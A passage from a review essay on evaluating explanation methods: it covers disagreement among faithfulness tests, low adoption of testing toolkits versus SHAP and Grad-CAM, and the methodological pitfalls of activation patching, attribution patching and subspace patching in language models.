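| Software | Integrated gradients | GradientShap | Plain gradient | Ratio |
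|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 | 8.3 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 | 216 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 | 1.3 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 | 5.9 |

The methods rank in the same order in every row, which is reassuring, but the experiment used only one image. The values differ by factors of thousands because each package changes the input differently by default. The gaps between methods differ too. A Captum user would conclude that the plain gradient is slightly worse than GradientShap, while a Quantus user would conclude that it is about 200 times worse. Le and colleagues advise against comparing values across toolkits and ask researchers to report the version and settings they used.

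### How many people adopted them

Testing software attracted much less attention than explanation software. Le and colleagues collected GitHub star counts around December 2022, when the explanation toolkit Captum had about 3,600 stars and AI Explainability 360 had 1,200. The testing toolkits Quantus and OpenXAI had 271 and 121. All twelve testing toolkits together had 607, about a sixth of Captum's total.

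Captum had thirteen times as many GitHub stars as Quantus partly because it was older. It had been public since 2019, while the Quantus paper had been out for only ten months. Per month, Captum had gained perhaps three or four times as many stars. The counts are also four years old, and they don't include the tests that Captum's users already had.

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) adapted code from Captum and Quantus for one of the largest comparisons of explanation methods so far. But incentives probably held back wider use of the testing code, because a bad score gives researchers a reason to leave out a heatmap they could otherwise put in a paper. None of these projects measured whether people who ran the tests changed methods afterward, so there is no direct evidence that the software corrected misplaced trust.

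### Whether the tests agree

Even careful testing may not show which method is best. Tomsett and colleagues tested four attribution methods and an edge detector on a network trained on small photographs. When they deleted the most relevant pixels first, gradient times input ranked highest if they replaced the pixels with the average colour, but SHAP ranked highest if they used random colours. When they deleted the least relevant pixels first, the rankings reversed, and the edge detector was among the best because it ranks flat areas such as sky last, and painting over them removes little information.

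The rankings also varied from image to image. Their consistency was at most 0.48 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete consistency, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. These results come from one network and one dataset, so they show that the tests can fail but not how often.

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023), Stassin, Englebert and colleagues compared 14 tests on nine real explanation methods and three dummy ones, such as random maps. Some tests gave highly correlated results, so running several of those together may add little information. The dummy methods also showed limits in how reliably the tests rank methods.

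Klein and colleagues compared 17 explanation methods using 20 tests on photographs, 3D scans and sets of points in space. Occlusion, which removes patches one at a time, ranked second of the 17 on images by one measure of faithfulness and sixteenth by another. For occlusion and three other methods, the tests agreed significantly better than chance in only about 27% of cases. Klein and colleagues also found that neither SmoothGrad nor VarGrad substantially improved faithfulness, contrary to the ROAR results for VarGrad.

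The tests did mostly agree on some methods. On images, LIME ranked no higher than ninth and KernelSHAP no higher than eighth on any of the 11 faithfulness tests, and both ranked near the bottom on most of them. Klein and colleagues advise against using either on such complex inputs. But LIME had the best average faithfulness rank on the sets of points. Expected Gradients, which Captum calls GradientShap, did consistently well on faithfulness and stability. None of the 18 earlier studies that Klein and colleagues reviewed had tested it, even though the software was available.

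Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, traced part of the disagreement to what replaces the deleted pixels, so a researcher's choice of replacement partly determines which method scores best. They proved that for a linear model, gradient times input and integrated gradients are among the best methods if the test replaces pixels with zeros. If it adds random noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best. Similarly, if one investment is larger and another has a higher return, setting the larger one to zero loses more money, but a random change of the same size matters more in the one with the higher return.

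Insertion tests gave steadier rankings because of a flaw in their scoring. Picard and colleagues found that 80% of an insertion score came from images very unlike the training data, so methods may have scored well by quickly making a blank image resemble that data. None of the usual replacements for missing pixels both removed the information and kept that resemblance. The researchers therefore designed a new replacement for each model, which improved the trade-off but didn't remove it.

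### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have continued to release new packages without settling how explanations should be tested. Afful (2025) released *ExplainBench*, a common interface for testing SHAP, LIME and a third method on data about loans, income and criminal defendants. He still described the field as lacking standard evaluation practices, three years after Quantus and OpenXAI were released.

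Convenient tests can also be wrong. *xai_evals* (Seth, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) describes a package from the company AryaXAI that both makes and tests explanations. The paper's formula for faithfulness multiplies each change in output by the size of the feature's score, so doubling every score doubles the result. Its "monotonicity" formula counts how often neighbouring features have scores with the same sign and doesn't use the model's output, so an explanation that gives every feature a score of 1 would get full marks for any model.

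*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that deletion-type tests on language models can be unfair, because they may remove more text for a method that gives many words high scores than for a method that picks out a few. The paper proposes correcting for the expected loss of information. Tests of explanations that language models write in words can also be unreliable. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two faithfulness tests gave conflicting results on 48% of cases from one question-answering dataset, averaged over four models.

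Despite these criticisms, deletion and insertion remain standard tests. *Learn to Rank* (2026) used both to evaluate a new attribution method for images, and added other tests to show that the gains weren't artefacts of what the method had been trained to do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using a variety of tests in this way and reporting where they disagree.

### Choosing a test for a purpose

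Some disagreement between tests of explanations is legitimate. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant 0.6 for having savings, a guarantor or both, and adds 0.4 for a steady job only if the applicant has at least one of those. An applicant with all three scores 1. A sufficiency test keeps one feature and removes the rest, while a comprehensiveness test removes only that feature. Savings or the guarantor does best on the sufficiency test, because either alone scores 0.6 and the job alone scores 0. The job does best on the comprehensiveness test, because removing it lowers the score to 0.6 and removing either of the others leaves it at 1.

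| Feature | Score if it is the only one kept | Score if it is the only one removed |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Steady job | 0 | 0.6 |

Savings ranks higher on sufficiency because it preserves more of the score on its own, while the job ranks higher on comprehensiveness because removing it lowers the score more. Both rankings are correct, and more data or better software wouldn't make them agree.

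Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that any one of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can rank two explanations in the opposite order from the other two. They argue that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation claims about the model. This seems right for a lender, but it doesn't justify every disagreement between metrics. Few people who ask why a network classified an image as a bird have a reason to prefer replacing removed pixels with black rather than grey.

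Their case study is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must accurately state the main reasons. Under the official guidance, a lender can identify those reasons by comparing the applicant with everyone who applied, or only with those at or just above the passing score. The choice of comparison group can change which reasons the lender gives, just as the choice of background data can change a SHAP explanation.

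## How use changed before and after the criticism

By the end of 2020, researchers had published serious objections to most of the popular attribution methods. Guided backpropagation had failed the randomization tests, researchers had criticized attention heatmaps, and several papers had questioned what SHAP's scores mean. Users who took these objections seriously could test their explanations more often or switch methods. The records are incomplete, but they suggest that most users did little testing.

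### Papers that did not test their explanations

*What's meant by explainable model* (Mainali and Weber, 2023) examined 187 papers from 2016 to 2022. Each paper applied a model to a practical problem, added explanations afterwards and described the model as explainable or interpretable. In 152 of them (81%), the researchers did not evaluate the explanations. Any experiment on the quality of the explanations counted as an evaluation, even a case study.

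| Explanations in the paper | Evaluated | Not evaluated | Share not evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 10 | 92 | 90% |
| LIME | 3 | 14 | 82% |
| Several methods, such as SHAP and LIME | 6 | 13 | 68% |
| A new method | 16 | 33 | 67% |

Researchers who used only SHAP tested it least. Its well-known package may have made testing seem unnecessary, and reviewers probably also ask more questions about a method they have never seen. The share of papers without any testing is lower among those that used several methods, partly because Mainali and Weber counted comparing methods as an evaluation.

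Mainali and Weber kept only papers that mentioned SHAP or LIME, so their sample can't show what share of the field used either. They also dropped 201 of their 487 search results because they weren't open access, and one person classified the rest. Their total combines papers from before and after the main criticisms, so it shows that testing was rare but not whether it became more common.

The selection rule treats SHAP and LIME alike, so comparing them is more useful. Six times as many papers used SHAP alone as used LIME alone. Yet in May 2023, Google Scholar showed 12,740 citations for the SHAP paper and 12,504 for the LIME paper. Many people apparently cite LIME as background and then run SHAP, so citations are a poor measure of use, even for a method as famous as LIME. The paper on influence functions had 2,193 citations, about a sixth as many as either, which is consistent with the extra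 work that method requires.

### What downloads can show

SHAP's downloads appear to have kept growing. ClickPy's *shap* page recorded 7.5 million downloads in a month when version 0.47.2 was the latest. In 2026, a package leaderboard's *shap* page recorded 12.3 million in 30 days. The two services may count differently, so the increase is only approximate. SHAP's developers are also still working on it. CERN's *shap 0.51.0* page dates that version to March 2026.

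LIME has had no release since June 2020, according to piwheels' *lime* page, but DepScope's *lime* page still shows about 112,700 downloads a week. Anyone who installs the standard package therefore gets default settings that predate much of the criticism.

On data.code.gouv.fr, a French government service, the *Package Usage* page for SHAP shows 6.77 million downloads in a month. The service gives comparable figures of 372,000 for LIME and 229,000 for Captum, though none of the figures are dated. SHAP therefore had about 18 times as many downloads as LIME, a much bigger lead than either the citations or Mainali and Weber's sample would suggest.

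Part of SHAP's lead may come from software that installs it automatically. The same service lists 298 packages that depend on SHAP, compared with 64 for LIME and 51 for Captum. Someone who installs a package that depends on SHAP adds to SHAP's count without choosing it, and may never use it. But the count leaves out people who get SHAP values directly from XGBoost or LightGBM.

Sudden changes in downloads can be just as hard to interpret. R Observatory lists 163,200 downloads of the R version of LIME over a year, but only 8,100 in the last 90 days, a fall from roughly 560 a day earlier in the year to 90. R users may have lost interest, or an automated system may have stopped downloading the package.

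There is even less evidence for the years around 2018, when the randomization tests appeared. PyPI Stats, which publishes download counts for Python packages, keeps only 180 days of data. A complete record would still need to be adjusted for the growing number of people who train models, since a method can lose favour and still gain users.

### Which methods researchers chose

Reviews of published studies are better evidence of use than download counts because reviewers read the papers. Grad-CAM is the usual choice in medical imaging. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies from 2022 to 2026 and counted 76 uses of explanation methods, including 36 of Grad-CAM, nine of attention maps and six of SHAP.

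Researchers in 56 of the 61 dental studies checked in some way whether the explanation highlighted a plausible part of the anatomy. In 28, clinicians or other experts reviewed the explanations. But none of the studies tested faithfulness, and only one measured clinicians' trust. Many would still meet Mainali and Weber's looser definition of an evaluation, even though they offer no evidence that their heatmaps reflect the model.

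The type of data seems to affect the choice of method a lot. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* covers studies that used photographs. Of the 47 that explained their models, 31 used Grad-CAM, three used SHAP and one used LIME. *Explainable artificial intelligence in breast cancer detection and risk prediction* (2024) covers a wider range of models. SHAP was the most common method there, used in 13 of 30 studies, but none of those 13 used it on a deep network.

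Software engineering researchers have spread their choices more widely. *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for Machine/Deep Learning-based Software Engineering Research* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) covers 108 papers from 2012 to 2024 about models for tasks such as finding bugs. The largest group, about 34%, used ready-made toolkits, prominently LIME and SHAP. Another 23% used models people can read directly, such as decision trees, and about 10% used attention weights.

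Cao and colleagues also looked at why researchers picked a method. The reasons fell into three groups: whether the method suited the task, whether it worked with the model, and what the intended users wanted. These are sensible reasons, but a method can satisfy all three and still be unfaithful.

For models that read ordinary text, the evidence consists mostly of individual cases. In *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning*, Sutoyo, Avgeriou and Capiluppi (2026) used SHAP and LIME to explain a model that finds reports of design problems in software projects, and asked experts to evaluate both methods. The experts found both useful and generally preferred LIME because it was clearer and easier to use. This is good evidence about usability, but the experts could not see whether the highlighted words had caused the prediction.

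### Grad-CAM on a new kind of network

Grad-CAM did better than most methods on the randomization tests, so its popularity in imaging could be a reasonable response to the evidence. But those tests used convolutional networks. Since late 2020, many researchers have switched to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and represent each patch as a token. These models lack the convolutional feature maps that Grad-CAM relies on, so users must choose a substitute.

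Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, show how much this decision matters. The user has to choose a layer, one of six kinds of internal representation within that layer, and one of two ways to weight the gradients. For a standard model with 12 layers, that makes

$$12 \times 6 \times 2 = 144$$

possible maps. Wall and colleagues tried these choices on a photograph of a terrier that the model had classified correctly. Some maps highlighted the relevant part of the image, some highlighted the surroundings, and others looked almost inverted.

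Some maps from the last layer were nearly blank. The classifier in this model uses only an extra token that summarises the image, not the final patch tokens. The class score therefore has no gradient with respect to those patch tokens, and weighting a map by that gradient leaves it blank.

A researcher who reports only that they "used Grad-CAM" on a vision transformer has therefore left out most of the method. Wall and colleagues read 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to such models, and recorded how each one supported the choice:

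| Support for using Grad-CAM on a transformer | Papers |
|---|---|
| Cited only methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 |
| Justified an adaptation, or cited an earlier one | 26 |
| Cited a relevant adaptation but didn't say whether they used it | 18 |
| Cited only pytorch-grad-cam, a free package | 17 |
| Cited nothing | 13 |

The papers came from a few large computer-vision and machine-learning venues and one open-access journal, so other fields may differ. Of these papers, 135 used Grad-CAM only to make a picture, which limits the harm if the picture was wrong. But 23 used it as part of a larger method and 17 used it for measurement, so a poor choice of map could also have affected their results.

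The software turns the transformer's tokens back into a grid and draws the usual heatmap, so users may not realise that anything has changed. This is some of the clearest evidence that packaging a method as software can hide a scientific decision. Only 17 papers cited the package alone, but some of the 101 may have used it without saying so.

The number of these papers peaked in 2024. Wall and colleagues suggest that researchers may have begun moving to methods designed for transformers, but their count for 2026 is incomplete because they searched in April of that year.

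### Guided backpropagation after 2018

Guided backpropagation failed the randomization tests, so its use should have fallen if the criticism changed researchers' habits. Recent medical studies do seem to use it rarely. It is missing from Al-Hammad and colleagues' table of methods and from the methods listed in the breast cancer and oral cancer reviews.

However, this doesn't establish a decline. All the dental studies date from 2022 or later, so they can't show what dental researchers used before the tests, and guided backpropagation may never have been common in that field. The dental and oral cancer reviews describe the method used in seven studies only as "saliency maps", which might include guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM could also have displaced it simply by producing maps that are easier to read. The breast cancer review also includes layer-wise relevance propagation, even though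 the usual versions of that method failed the same test.

Developers kept guided backpropagation in their libraries. Captum offers it, and Salesforce included it in OmniXAI, released in 2022, four years after the tests. Keeping a discredited method available is reasonable because researchers need working code to repeat the tests that discredited it. But a user who sees guided backpropagation in a menu next to integrated gradients has no reason to suspect a problem unless the documentation mentions one. MATLAB's worked example is more useful than a warning because it includes the randomization test.

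A small tool for explaining text classifiers offers a clearer case of someone dropping a criticised method. On PyPI's *lime audit* page, its developer reports rejecting attention weights because of Jain and Wallace's paper. The developer also rejected SHAP, which was slow and computationally demanding on a free server, and settled on LIME with 300 altered copies of each text. One developer's choice is weak evidence about the field, and researchers still used attention maps nine times in the dental studies.

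### Easy tools that few people used

Most packages that put several explanation methods behind one command are almost unknown, which suggests that convenience isn't enough to make a tool popular. *model-explain*, described on its PyPI Stats page as a single interface for LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and other methods, had 351 downloads in a month. Three similar packages had even fewer: 115 for *explainy*, 62 for *explainableai* and 20 for *xplainml*.

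A more successful example, *explainerdashboard*, lets users quickly build an interactive page of explanations. It has 2,400 stars on GitHub and about 59,000 monthly downloads on ClickPy, compared with 7.5 million for SHAP. IBM's AI Explainability 360 also stayed fairly small despite its tutorials and web demonstration.

All four little-known packages install SHAP as a component. Their developers made SHAP slightly easier to use, but it was already easy, so few people had a reason to switch. Convenience probably matters most when researchers would otherwise have to write the method themselves. Once one package has removed that work, a second needs some other advantage to attract users.

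### What else could explain the persistence

Entrenchment means that people keep using a method after evidence against it because testing or replacing it costs more than keeping it. Several other explanations are possible, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Entrenchment | People keep a method even where a better one is available |
| No better replacement | Careful comparisons produce no clear winner |
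| The appeal of Shapley's axioms | SHAP does better than LIME, which has no such theorem |
| Methods that work on any model | LIME and SHAP both do better than methods tied to one kind of network |
| Regulation | Researchers in regulated fields usually explain their models |
| Reviewers who expect a plot | Most papers include one, often only as an illustration |
| Ignorance of the criticism | People who know about it test their explanations or switch |
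| Uses the criticism doesn't touch | Methods survive mainly where tests found no fault |

Researchers have developed many newer methods. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) covers 57 papers that develop, evaluate or analyse methods in Grad-CAM's family. The references in *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) include S-LIME, OptiLIME and GLIME, which all attempt to improve on LIME. Users have mostly ignored such successors. The dental studies used Grad-CAM 36 times, but Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM, EigenCAM, FullGrad and CAMERAS only six times in total.

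But newer methods aren't necessarily better. In a large comparison, Klein and colleagues found that tests of faithfulness often disagree, so a dental researcher who keeps Grad-CAM is not ignoring an obvious improvement. The lack of a clear winner is a good reason not to switch, but it doesn't justify skipping a randomization test, which needs no replacement method. It therefore fails to account for Mainali and Weber's 152 papers.

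The theory behind SHAP may have helped it pull ahead of LIME. *Deconstructing the Crystal Ball* (2025), a review of research on predicting start-up success, calls SHAP the new mainstream technique and says researchers increasingly value its basis in game theory and its ability to work on any model. LIME also works on any model, so that ability can't explain SHAP's lead. But SHAP also has a fast version for trees, and its developers still update it. Salih and colleagues point out that it offers several plots that cover single predictions or whole datasets, while LIME draws one plot per prediction. The available data don't show how much each of these advantages contributed to SHAP's lead.

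Researchers working with images seem to care little whether an explanation method works on any model. In the oral cancer studies, they chose Grad-CAM 31 times as often as LIME, even though Grad-CAM needs access to the network's gradients and internal layers and LIME doesn't. *Segmentation-Free 3D Deep Learning for CT-Based Chronic Rhinosinusitis Classification* says Grad-CAM is popular because users don't have to modify the network, and *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* says researchers often used it because it is easy to visualise. *Capsule Neural Networks with Bayesian Optimization for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection* calls it the "de facto standard" for medical images, so its popularity may itself have been a reason to use it.

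Regulation and reviewers' expectations can account for why a paper includes an explanation, but not for which method it uses. Even their role in whether a paper includes one looks doubtful in medicine, a heavily regulated field. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found explanations in only 40 of 213 studies, and *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* found them mentioned in five of 20. Together with the oral cancer review, that makes 92 of 360 studies, or about a quarter, so most were evidently published without an explanation.

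A weaker version of the claim about reviewers could still be true. Reviewers might accept a paper with no explanation but expect a heatmap from anyone who calls a model explainable. The 135 transformer papers that used Grad-CAM only for pictures fit this, though researchers may also add pictures because they like them. Checking this would require the reviewers' reports.

It is hard to tell from published papers who was unaware of a criticism, because researchers can know about one without citing it. Some people who knew about the problems did change their methods, like the developer who rejected attention weights. Others had defensible reasons to keep using the same ones. Salih and colleagues documented how correlated features distort SHAP and LIME, but concluded that both still have substantial value and proposed ways to check how stable their rankings are. It would be useful to count how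 many of Mainali and Weber's 152 untested papers cite any criticism of the method they used.

The idea that methods survive where the criticism doesn't apply explains much of this pattern of use. The randomization tests did not cover SHAP on decision trees, and Grad-CAM on convolutional networks mostly passed them. These are two of the most common uses in the reviews. But SHAP's problems with correlated features apply directly to medical measurements such as weight and cholesterol, and Grad-CAM's results on convolutional networks are not evidence that it works on transformers. In both cases, researchers seem to have extended a method's good reputation beyond the evidence for it.

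The best example of entrenchment may be the importance scores built into tree packages, such as feature gain, which are older than any of these toolkits. *Deconstructing the Crystal Ball* reports that many start-up studies still rank features by these scores. The scores can be biased and don't explain single predictions. The main tree packages can already compute SHAP values instead, so switching would take almost no work. The remaining obstacle is mostly learning that the two scores differ and why that matters.

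## Tools for intervening on a model's internal activations

Attribution methods score the parts of an input, while mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network through its internal activations and weights. In a language model, researchers mostly study attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. Attention heads and MLP layers both read from and add to a running total called the residual stream.

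The basic experiment is to change an activation and see how the output changes. This is better evidence than a heatmap because it directly measures how the model responds. But the researcher has to choose the activation's new value and how to measure the effect. Free software made the experiment easy to run before anyone had systematically compared these choices.

### Three libraries

Neel Nanda created TransformerLens in 2022. He writes on its project page that he had left Anthropic's interpretability team and was "extremely frustrated" by the free software for studying models' internals. One line of code loads GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, and a second runs it on a text and returns its output and activations. Users can also attach functions that edit, remove or replace activations as the model runs. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural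 Networks*, call the library a key practical tool for such experiments.

nnsight, from Northeastern University, works with any PyTorch network. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, give the example of three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make the model invert its answer, producing "lie" where it would have produced "truth". Activating them takes three lines of code, compared with six in ordinary PyTorch. With one extra setting, the same code runs on a large model that the project hosts on shared computers.

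Users of pyvene, a library from Stanford, describe an intervention in a short configuration that others can download and rerun. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) shows how to take activations from a run on "The capital of Italy is" and insert them into a run on "The capital of Spain is".

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found broadly similar patching speeds in these three libraries and a fourth. They advise choosing by usability, features and fit with existing work. This is sensible for software that performs the same operation, but it leaves the scientific choices to the user.

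### Activation patching

Swapping activations between two runs is called activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one part's activation with the saved one.

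A common score is the logit difference. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities, so here the score is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Suppose it is 4 on the clean run, −1 on the corrupted run and 2 after patching. The patch has then recovered

$$\frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{2-(-1)}{4-(-1)} = 0.6$$

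of the difference between the two prompts.

The shares for different parts need not add up to 1, so a share of 60% doesn't mean that the patched part produces 60% of the behavior. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, in groups of 3, 5 or 10. At its peak, the joint effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. Kevin Meng and colleagues had also patched layers in groups in their well-known 2022 study of where factual recall happens in GPT-2 XL. Patching single layers gave only a weak peak.

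### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs another run for every part tested. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass:

$$\hat{I}(n) = (n' - n)\cdot\frac{\partial s}{\partial n}$$

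Here $n$ is a part's activation on the original prompt, $n'$ is its activation on the other prompt, and $s$ is the score. The estimate has the same form as gradient times input. If $n'$ is zero, it equals gradient times input for an internal activation, with the sign reversed.

It also has the same weakness where the gradient is flat. Suppose a head's attention to a word is the sigmoid of a number $u$, which is 6 on the original prompt and 0 on the other prompt. Patching lowers the attention from about 0.998 to 0.5. But the slope at $u = 6$ is about 0.0025, so the estimated change is about −0.015, or 3% of the real change.

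Kramár and colleagues found that this happens in practice, and that attribution patching can also miss a part whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a part raises the score by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, its total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01.

Their corrected version, AtP\*, has a fix for each problem. For the queries and keys that determine attention, it recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the sizes of the estimates. Effects that cancel in one pass are then less likely to cancel in all of them.

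Other fixes closely follow earlier attribution methods. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) lists one that sums gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does, and another that replaces gradients with propagation coefficients.

But users of attribution patching, unlike users of saliency maps, can check an estimate against the exact patch. Kramár and colleagues recommend doing this for the parts with the largest estimates, and patching random groups of the others to put an upper bound on how much the method could have missed. Zhang and colleagues also use exact patches to correct the estimates they don't check. Because the errors on a prompt often share a sign, the researchers measure a small sample of parts exactly and shift the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. On Google's Gemma-2-9B, this left 17% to 26% less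 error than using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates.

### Corrupting the prompt and choosing a score

Even with exact patches, the results depend on how the user sets up the experiment. Much of the evidence for this comes from one task in GPT-2 small. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified a circuit for this task, meaning a group of connected parts thought to account for most of the model's performance on it.

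Zhang and Nanda compared two ways to corrupt a prompt. One adds random noise to the embeddings of the important words, as Meng and colleagues did. The other replaces those words with similar ones, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower". When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, noise produced a clear peak in the MLP layers around layer 16, but swapping words produced no obvious peak. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they patched together. But in some arithmetic tasks, swapping words gave the sharper result.

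Noise probably distorts the results by putting the model into states that did not occur in training. On the names task, certain heads copy the right name to the output. These heads gave that name 0.58 of their attention on clean prompts, but with noise they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping words instead of adding noise where possible. They note that Hooker and colleagues and Janzing and colleagues had raised similar concerns about attribution methods.

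Convenient code can keep an older setting in use. The pyvene paper, published six months after this advice, reproduces Meng and colleagues' main result in about 20 lines of code. A replication should use the original noise, but researchers who adapt the example to a new question will also use that noise unless they change it.

The choice of score can also hide important heads. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects by the right name's probability, a harmful head had to score below −0.027 to be detected. But the corrupted prompts had already reduced that probability to 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. One head known to work against the right answer scored −0.022 and went undetected. They did detect it using the logit difference, which has no such floor.

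The results even depended on which name was changed. Changing the second "John" missed most of the three heads that copy the right name, while changing the first "John" and "Mary" found all three with almost every technique.

### What replaces a removed part

To test a whole circuit, researchers usually remove everything outside it and see whether the model still does the task. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identified six choices in such tests, including whether to remove parts of the model or the connections between them, at which tokens to do so, and what to put in their place. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made all the same choices.

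Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues varied the test and got scores ranging from below 0% to above 100%. The version that best fits the original hypothesis removes connections outside the circuit at specific tokens. Its median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit alone typically produced a larger logit difference in favor of the right name than the full model did.

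Part of the variation came from whether researchers averaged before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% of the average. But it recovers 75% on the first prompt and 200% on the second, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, which gave lower scores on their task than averaging the percentages.

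The choice of replacement is harder to settle because it changes what the circuit has to do. Replacing an activation with zero deletes all its information. Replacing it with an average over similar prompts, or with its value on another prompt, deletes only what varies between prompts. Researchers can therefore use averages if they take for granted that a name should come next, or zeros if they want to include the mechanism that decides this.

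Using tiny transformers compiled from known programs, Miller and colleagues showed that the effect of intervening on a connection can depend on the replacement value. One network calculates what share of the letters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input, so swapping in the value from another input changes nothing, but setting the connection to zero breaks the network.

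Earlier researchers had included this connection in the correct circuit, but their search methods seemed to miss it because they replaced activations with ones from other inputs, or approximated doing so. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to define the circuit and to search for it, and adapted two of the methods to work on connections, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. Which circuit is correct depends on what counts as absent, much as an integrated gradients result depends on the choice of baseline.

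### Patching a single direction

Models often spread a piece of information over many neurons, so researchers also patch directions, which are weighted combinations of activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction until swapping the value along it between two runs has the desired effect on the output. pyvene includes DAS.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a patch can work without finding anything the model normally uses. Consider a network that turns an input $x$ into three activations and then back into $x$:

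$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first activation never affects the output, and the second is always zero, so all the information passes through the third. If we take the activations' component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run on 5 and patch it into a run on 1, the activations become $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch produces the same output as a run on 5 by using a difference in the first activation to make the second nonzero, so its success doesn't show that it has located where the network stores $x$.

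Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the names task. DAS found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to carry the order of the names, although Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for that layer. Makelov and colleagues then removed the part of this direction that cannot affect the layer's output. For comparison, they did the same with a direction in the residual stream.

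| Patch | Fall in the logit difference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The patch was meant to make the model choose the wrong name. Replacing the whole MLP layer slightly increased the model's preference for the right name, while replacing one direction in it cut that preference almost in half. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of this effect. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, so Makelov and colleagues did not reject directional patching altogether.

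In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to the word "illusion". The group had developed DAS and included most of pyvene's developers. They argued that the test would also reject the toy network's third activation, which plainly carries the information. Removing its disconnected part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

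This result depends on the direction having been shortened. Patching along a direction normally requires rescaling it to length 1, and doing so gives 5 again. But the misleading direction also gives 5 when rescaled, so the toy network can't show whether the test works.

The reply's practical objections are stronger. Switching 4.2% of answers is a poor result for a model that gets 91.6% right, and Wu and colleagues would have concluded that they had found nothing. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it probably wouldn't work for other facts.

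Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the first objection. Several parts of a model often contribute to the same signal, so a part that halves the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. The two groups largely agree on the measurements, since Wu and colleagues also switched about 4% of answers in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream. Users can also patch the whole layer as a precaution, which takes little extra work. If one direction has a large effect and the whole layer has none, any claim about that direction needs more evidence.

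### Which models researchers studied

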